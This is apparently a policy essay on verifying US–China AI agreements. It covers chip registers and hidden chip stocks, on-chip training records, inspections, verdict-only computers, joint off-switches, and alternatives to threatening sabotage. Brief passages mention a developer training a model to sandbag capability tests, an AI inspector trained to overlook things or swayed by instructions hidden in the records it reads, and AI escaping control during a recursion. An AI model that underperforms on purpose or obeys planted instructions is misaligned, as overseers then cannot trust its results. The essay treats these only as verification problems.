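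### How many chips a hidden project needs

At a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, an H100 chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A hidden training run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need about 290,000 such chips to finish in that time, and one of 10²⁶ would need about 29,000.

Better algorithms reduce these numbers. The table applies the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite.

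| Run that would produce the model today | Chips needed today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 960 | 320 | 110 |

Within a year, a project that needs 29,000 chips today could fit on a single site with fewer than the roughly 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably detect. The 29,000-chip project could already escape detection by splitting its chips among about 30 sites, if it could train efficiently across them. A patient developer could also use only a third as many chips by running them for 300 days.

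A register would have to be very accurate to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁷ operations, because the 290,000 chips in the calculation are only 1.4% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Existing records therefore cannot rule out such a run, although bringing that many chips together in secret would be difficult.

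Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models come to need less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. If states tracked all new production, the hidden stock would stop growing. But inspectors who could accept 29,000 undetected chips this year could accept only 9,600 next year for the same assurance.

### Accounting for how chips are used

Once inspectors know about a datacenter, they can compare the work its owner declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 100 days, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the declared work adds up to only 2.5 × 10²⁶, inspectors can ask the owner to account for the rest. But if they can estimate the total only to within 10%, a secret run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall within the margin of error and could go undetected.

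*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes collecting data with power sensors and taps on the cables between chips. Owners could add some versions of these devices to existing datacenters. Harack and colleagues think states might develop and install them within several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related system that would monitor all data entering and leaving a datacenter. It would store only hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data is altered. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches the hashes, and a secret job would leave traffic that the declared work could not have produced. The system does not address chips in undeclared datacenters.

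An owner might also falsely declare forbidden work as something permitted, so inspectors would need a way to test the code itself. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress.

### Records of training on the chip

Many later proposals build on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its name from a language model. Shavit's system would work in four steps:

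1. At random times, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model it is training and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer shows that the declared training run would have produced those hashes, using a method that keeps the data and the model private.

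Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If 1% of a country's chips took part and all of them kept usable records, checking 230 random chips would give a 90% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% took part, inspectors would have to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

Shavit estimates how much inspection would be needed in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

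The number of inspectors needed rises as the forbidden run gets smaller. Detecting a run of 10²⁴ operations would require about 2,300 inspectors. The world already has about twice as many frontier chips as Shavit assumed, although many are slower.

The system reliably catches only runs at least twice as large as the limit, so inspectors would have to set their own limit lower. Some chips would also need an exemption, because inspectors have no simple way to distinguish AI training from work such as climate modeling. Timing may matter most for AI deterrence, because a state that discovers a forbidden run 30 days after it ends may find that the developer has already copied and deployed the model. Shavit suggests checking continuously for smaller runs, which would catch a large one before it finished but require more inspections.

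### Site visits and interviews

Inspectors at a datacenter can compare serial numbers with the register and look for undeclared cables. They can also ask people how the laboratory works, so visits are one of the few measures that could help verify an intelligence recursion. An engineer might be able to say who chose the last ten experiments, and if two engineers gave different answers, the inspectors would have reason to ask more questions.

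Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing people outside the laboratory, such as cooling technicians and hardware vendors. A large secret project needs many such people, and not all of them would know what to hide. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations against chip smugglers, but expect these to be little use against a government's own violations.

Visits and interviews need no new technology, but a government can prepare for them by moving equipment, coaching staff or delaying access. Inspectors also learn information unrelated to the agreement. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage, so that inspectors never have to enter the datacenter. This would better protect the laboratory's secrets, but inspectors would no longer see who was doing the research.

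### Machines that report only a verdict

A computer program can check secret data against a rule and report only whether the data comply. Unlike a human inspector, it can be built to retain nothing else, and both governments can read its code beforehand. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data.

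The demonstration relied on confidential computing, features in recent AI chips that protect data while the chips process it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined American or Chinese attempt to break in.

For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral datacenter that both states would build and guard. The inspected state would bring its data, with hashes to show that it had actually used that data. The inspecting state would bring its own tests, which it could keep secret so that its rival couldn't prepare for them. Only the result would leave the datacenter.

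Ordinary code works best for rules that a computer can calculate, such as a limit on operations. It could also test a model for dangerous capabilities, although a developer might train the model to do badly on purpose. A recursion would be harder to identify, because code can count the training runs a person approved but can't easily detect whether that person made a decision or merely clicked a button.

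An AI inspector could read the laboratory's records and make that judgment, much as Claude rated the autonomy of Anthropic's research tasks. But nobody can yet check a large AI model line by line, as two governments can with ordinary code. Each government would worry that the other had trained the inspector to overlook something, or that a hidden instruction in the records could change its verdict. As a safeguard, each side could bring its own AI inspector and send in people when the two disagreed.

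*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including finding covert projects, monitoring high-risk organizations and checking declared chips. Verifying a recursion threshold would probably require several of these at once, because any single sign of human control would be fairly easy to fake.

### Joint off-switches

An off-switch would let states stop a forbidden project without sabotaging it. In one design, a chip works only while it has a valid digital license, so the authorities can stop it by refusing to renew the license. A simpler version is to gather the chips into monitored sites where the power can be cut. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort. Four of the eight proposals they compare include some kind of kill switch.

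It is hard to decide who should control a mechanism for turning off AI chips. If either state can turn off the other's chips, it can threaten hospitals and businesses in an unrelated dispute, but if both have to agree, the accused state can refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action. That makes abuse less likely, but rival powers might not accept the votes of other countries on something so important.

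A laboratory with a 30-day license could finish a two-week recursion before the license expired. A daily license would leave much less time, but a technical fault in the licensing system could then shut down a country's AI within a day.

### Does counting fit AI?

Some critics think these measures rest on a mistake about what AI is. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group in Virginia, argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. AI is a general-purpose capability. They point out that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins on the same day "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument.)

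The argument is persuasive against counting models or trying to separate civilian from military uses, but weaker against counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on AI hardware, including chips already in circulation, and no government can enforce those controls without knowing roughly where the chips are.

Dodge and Hochberg give evidence that chip restrictions are hard to enforce. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would go, and Chinese organizations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat on any treaty while American courts hold American companies to it. If they are right, the United States would need better verification than China would, but they consider meaningful verification of a hostile government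 almost impossible.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspections can also fail by revealing too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a formal model to show that an arms control agreement must let the inspecting state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. If catching cheating requires more access than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race.

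The earlier decision rule shows how this could happen under MAIM. Suppose a state is 20% sure that its rival has crossed the threshold, and its sabotage would work only 30% of the time because it doesn't know which datacenter to attack. It would have to be 33% sure before acting, so it waits. The rival then admits inspectors, who find no violation, and the state's suspicion falls to 15%. But the inspectors also learn where the important work happens, which raises the chance of successful sabotage to 90% and lowers the required probability to 11%. The state now has a reason to attack because its suspicion, though lower than before, is above the required level.

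Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might reveal weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful agreements limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam. Iran has a similar reason to keep inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites.

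Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are nearby. By these standards, chip factories would be relatively easy to inspect because they are large, few and slow to build. A recursion would be among the hardest activities to inspect because it could look like ordinary commercial research, and the evidence would be in the same records as the laboratory's best ideas.

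Vaynman and Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could not tell its military uses from its civilian ones without seeing too much. They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's military forces, but Vaynman and Volpe expect that verifying a large AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data.

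Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because a machine that reports only a verdict could avoid that disclosure. The two groups disagree partly about how secure such machines can become, which nobody has yet tested against a major power. They also have different rules in mind. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest for limits on what a model can do or how an army uses it. Checking a limit on the number of chips reveals much less about algorithms, although it may still reveal targets.

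### Threatening sabotage to get inspections

Abecassis pointed out in an essay for MIRI that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because a state needs the inspections to make the threat credible. A rival that understands this could refuse the inspections and continue developing its AI.

The earlier thresholds that Abecassis prefers would avoid this problem, since a state can see chip factories and large datacenters from outside. A state might combine those thresholds with MAIM by demanding inspections once a rival's datacenters passed a visible size, then using the inspections to watch for a recursion.

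A defender of MAIM could also reply that the state does not need to know whether its rival has crossed the line, because the rival's response to a request for inspection is evidence. Shavit makes a similar point about audits, where refusing to cooperate suggests guilt. Suppose a state is 15% sure that its rival is racing and would attack only if it were at least 33% sure. It expects a racing rival to refuse inspections 90% of the time and an innocent one to refuse 20% of the time. If the rival refuses, the probability that it is racing rises to 44%, so the state's threat to attack becomes believable. If the rival accepts, the probability falls to 2%.

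This reply works only if innocent states usually accept inspections. If half of them would refuse to protect other secrets, a refusal raises the probability to just 24%, and the watching state still has no reason to attack. Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s shows how easily a government could misread such a refusal. Inspections that reveal less would therefore protect the watched state and also strengthen the threat, because a refusal would be more suspicious.

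### Practice in 2026 and what rivals could borrow

Some AI companies have begun to give outsiders unusually close access. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Those agreements allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. In early December the White House said that six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

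These evaluators can look for evidence that a recursion threshold requires, such as who directs the research and how much AI has sped it up. But they work with the companies' consent, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust American evaluators hired or admitted by American companies. Neither country is likely to give the other's inspectors the access an employee has.

The United States and China have made a much smaller start. Before Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's aim of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Under the resulting dialogue and incident channel, each government decides what to report, and the other has no agreed way to check it.

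Rival states could find the methods that evaluators develop more useful than the evaluators' access. Companies are learning which records show how research works and what they must redact to protect trade secrets. The two governments could agree on a common set of questions and have their own evaluators answer them. Confidential computing could also improve through commercial use before states rely on it. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, which would make later inspections less intrusive.

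The governments could also exchange hashes of their evaluators' evidence. The hashes would reveal almost nothing at first, but if the two sides later agreed to examine the evidence in a neutral datacenter, each could check that the other had not changed it since the exchange. This would preserve evidence about the laboratories the evaluators had visited, but it would not help find a project hidden from them.

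## Alternatives that drop the threat of sabotage

Inspections would help a state judge whether its rival has crossed a threshold. Three American proposals from early 2026 would make that judgment matter less, so a mistake would be less likely to start a war. Two would make AI projects and the societies around them harder to cripple, and the third would make a powerful state less frightening.

Under the earlier decision rule, a state would need to be 11% sure before attacking if sabotage had a 90% chance of success, and 33% sure if hardening cut that chance to 30%. If the rival also became half as likely to abuse its power, the harm from an unanswered crossing (*D*) would fall from 10 to 5, and the state would need to be 67% sure.

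### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign AI, and keep investing in its own to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the whole society to cope with cyberattacks and other disruption.

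Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He treats the promises as a base for further steps, such as working together to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

The strategy rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Testing a scientific discovery and manufacturing products based on it could still take years. If the forecast is right, no state would gain complete dominance all at once, so its rival would not face a moment when it had to attack or lose the chance.

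Some evidence supports this view. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also argues that AI development has no finish line, and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. But gradual progress can still be very fast. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-month lead is less than one doubling. If an intelligence recursion made research ten times faster, the same lead would be more than five doublings.

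Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change everything, and that leaders might act on a false belief that one was near. In February 2026 he thought neither government was behaving as though it expected one. Progress sped up and forecasts grew more alarming that autumn, so his observation is now weaker evidence.

### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a state with a large lead in AI could not safely invade or dictate terms to a well-prepared nuclear power. His argument does not depend on AI progress being gradual.

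To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. For a strike to succeed, the state would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

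Defense looks no easier. The rival could add decoys, use missiles that change course at random, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon points out that governments already fail to keep out large quantities of drugs.

Nuclear weapons also limit what wealth and conventional strength can achieve. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea is poor and weak, but it can accept a great deal of risk to protect its regime. An AI-driven economic boom in the United States would not make North Korea safe to invade.

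If Fearon is right, the watching state should give *D* a much lower value. In the earlier examples, a missile strike required 83% certainty and a covert cyberattack 10%. If *D* fell from 10 to 2, the cyberattack would require 50% certainty, and no level of certainty would justify the missile strike. His argument is therefore a stronger case against war than against covert sabotage.

The argument also assumes that the weaker state has time to respond. Most of Fearon's countermeasures involve building, moving or hiding something, which takes time. Hendrycks and Khoja think the main danger, more than any particular weapon, is a state that can produce and deploy breakthroughs faster than others can counter them. Fearon's best reply is that the leading state also needs factories, trained troops and thousands of practical decisions to turn an idea into a weapon. The two sides probably differ most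 on how far AI could shorten that work.

Fearon suggests protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption and random codes on paper. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 are a small test case for this proposal. AI may weaken some kinds of encryption, but mathematics alone cannot break a truly random code that its users keep secret and never reuse. A government that used both would still have some protection while it replaced the weakened encryption.

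Fearon does not rule out every danger. Better targeting, for instance, might help China seize Taiwan, even if it could not threaten the survival of the United States. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

His argument would also have to persuade the leaders who might order an attack. The collection's editors, summarizing Karl Mueller's chapter, note that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if one was technically impossible. In RAND's exercises, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action.

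### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), both at RAND, have since built a strategy around this problem of belief. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

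Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a later RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", under which the United States would spend money now to preserve options because nobody yet knows which course is best. The spending would cover emergency plans, AI safety and better knowledge of what AI systems can do at home and abroad.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), finds a contradiction in Rideout. The review notes that Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can recognize when a rival is close to AGI, but they rely on intelligence agencies to spot dangerous military uses of AI early enough to counter them.

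The objection is fair, but mistakes matter less under Rideout because the state responds to a warning by building a defense. If a countermeasure costs 0.05 and has an even chance of preventing a harm of 10, a government could justify it even if the harm were only 1% likely. If the warning proved false, the government would have wasted some money without attacking anyone.

A very fast recursion would still be a problem for rideout. If the rival's weapons improved faster than the United States could build defenses, resilience might only postpone defeat. The strategy is most convincing if new weapons take years to reach the battlefield, as Mazarr expects and Fearon thinks likely.

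Even if progress is slow, building resilience uses money and engineers that could otherwise go to research, since it requires spare datacenters and stricter security. Some of this spending might pay for itself, and RAND has suggested that a country good at managing AI risk could gain an advantage over its competitors if damaging AI incidents became common.

### Promising not to use the power

A state could also try to convince its rivals that they would be safe even if it became dominant. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might credibly promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling" it. The paper argues that this promise would serve US interests because the United States would give up an option it may not need in return for a lower risk of preventive war.

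They model the problem as a game in which the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

In this game, a state can't show good intentions just by spending money, because an aggressive state would spend it too in order to avoid the war and get the chance to dominate. A promise works better if breaking it carries a penalty, but the penalty must be at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and the harm to its reputation is worth 20, it will make the promise, wait and break it. The penalty may also shrink as the state grows stronger, since other countries would have less power to punish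 it.

A sincere promise can fail as well, because governments change. Let *t* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the power to dominate. If preventive war would cost the rival *c* and domination would cost it *V*, the rival holds back only if

*t* ≤ *c* / *V*

If *c* is 1 and *V* is 10, anything above a 10% chance of a change would lead to war. China could easily think the chance was higher, because a different American president might be in office when the technology arrived.

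Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain of American dominance, but they are more hopeful because real rivals would be unsure. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that decisive dominance is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China. The combined danger is 15%, above the 10% limit. Reducing only the last figure to 30% would cut the danger to 9%. The United States could therefore get below the limit by making itself somewhat less threatening, without having to prove that it was harmless.

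Patell and Guest propose several measures that Washington could start on soon:

- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave
- giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action

They expect each to be too weak alone, and some could backfire. For example, China might take new rules for secret AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming.

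More ambitious measures would limit what the United States could do. It might build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. American companies could still use the chips remotely. But the threat of losing the chips would restrain the United States only if it could not replace them or take them back by force. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems free of these limits. That would require much of the same verification as an agreement on thresholds.

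Hendrycks and Khoja are far more skeptical. They think Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They are probably right about a promise alone, but a package of measures that require sacrifices might still reduce the fear without removing it.

### The dispute over hardening

Placing chips abroad as hostages would make them easier to destroy, whereas Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure to survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, are closer to the hostage idea. They want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other, and warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

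Each side has to make assumptions that the other rejects.

| | Vulnerability keeps the peace | Resilience keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of war | Fear that a rival will become unstoppable | Temptation to cripple a rival by striking first |
| How AI power arrives | Possibly in a sudden leap | In uneven steps that others can answer |
| How a rival interprets hardening | As preparation for a bid for dominance | As self-defense |
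| What the watching state must detect | The approach of a dangerous threshold | Particular threats, early enough to counter them |
| Cost of being wrong | Mistaken sabotage starts a war | A well-defended project brings dominance or disaster |

Cold War history supports both. Mazarr argues that peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so protecting that ability was stabilizing. But protecting a datacenter, unlike protecting a missile silo, may also let its owner finish the project that the rival fears.

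Both sides could support better protection for hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems, which would make a country harder to coerce without helping it build superintelligence in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better protection against terrorists and criminals. The two sides disagree mainly about the few sites that could run an intelligence recursion.

Hardening those sites could be most dangerous while it is under way. A rival that would otherwise wait for a second indicator might attack on the first alarm if it expected the new defenses to make sabotage much less likely to work. Israel faced similar pressure to strike the Osirak reactor before it started up. Hardening is therefore safer if a state does it openly and early, before its rival has strong reason for suspicion.

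Even then, *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that Beijing could misread American resilience as preparation for a technological monopoly. An American promise not to attack might help, but China would have to weigh it against defenses that made the United States less afraid of retaliation.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen, Kokotajlo and four others, keeps the threat that Mazarr wants to remove. In it, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The public research would make it easier to see what the threat was a response to.

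### What would remain without the threat

Dropping the doctrine would not remove the means of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that cyber forces prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even in calm periods. A state that promised not to attack would probably keep these preparations in case its rival broke a similar promise. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has kept building them, and many American officials doubt the pledge.

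This argument gives strong reason to doubt that a pledge would end the danger, but weaker reason to threaten sabotage openly. Governments prepare for many wars they try to avoid. A pledge could still require approval from more senior officials before anyone used the access hackers had prepared, and it would remove the pressure to attack just because a rival had crossed a declared line.

The alternatives help less if the rival loses control of its AI, which Hendrycks and Khoja fear could happen during an intelligence recursion. An American promise of restraint would not make a Chinese laboratory more careful, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident. Mazarr's preparations would help with limited incidents, such as an AI that damaged a power grid, but they might not protect anyone from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

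The United States and China could reduce the risk of losing control of AI without force by sharing safety research and warning each other of accidents. If one country still began a recursion that its rival thought would get out of control, the rival would have a reason for sabotage despite any promise of peaceful use. A pledge not to attack could make an exception for that case, but the two governments would then have to agree on what counted as losing control and how anyone outside the laboratory would know.
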